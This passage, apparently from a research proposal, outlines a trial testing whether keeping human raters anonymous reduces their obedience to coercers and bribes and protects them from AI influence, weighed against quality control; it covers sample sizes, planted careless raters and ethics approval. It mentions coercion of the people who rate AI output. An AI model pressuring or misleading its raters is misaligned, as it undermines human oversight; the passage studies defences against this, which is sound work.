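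Experts would need to verify the answers to the comparisons beforehand, so that the organisers could tell forced errors from honest disagreement. With 200 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 40% to 27%. In the coin-flip group, a coercer with no information would guess correctly half the time, and 200 guesses would usually be enough to detect a success rate of 60%.

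The organisers should also pay a few raters to answer carelessly, without telling quality-control staff who they are. If the second and third designs reduced obedience and staff still found the careless raters, the conflict between secrecy and quality control would be much smaller than it seems. If staff missed them, developers would know how much the added protection weakened quality control. Raters who saw misleading answers would probably make similar mistakes under all three designs. If they made fewer mistakes under the more secret designs, secrecy would be more useful against AI influence than argued so far.

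An independent ethics board would have to approve the trial, and participants should be able to stop at any time without losing their basic pay. These limits would make the threats much milder than real ones, but the bribes could involve real money, so the trial would give better evidence about bribery than about threats to someone's family.
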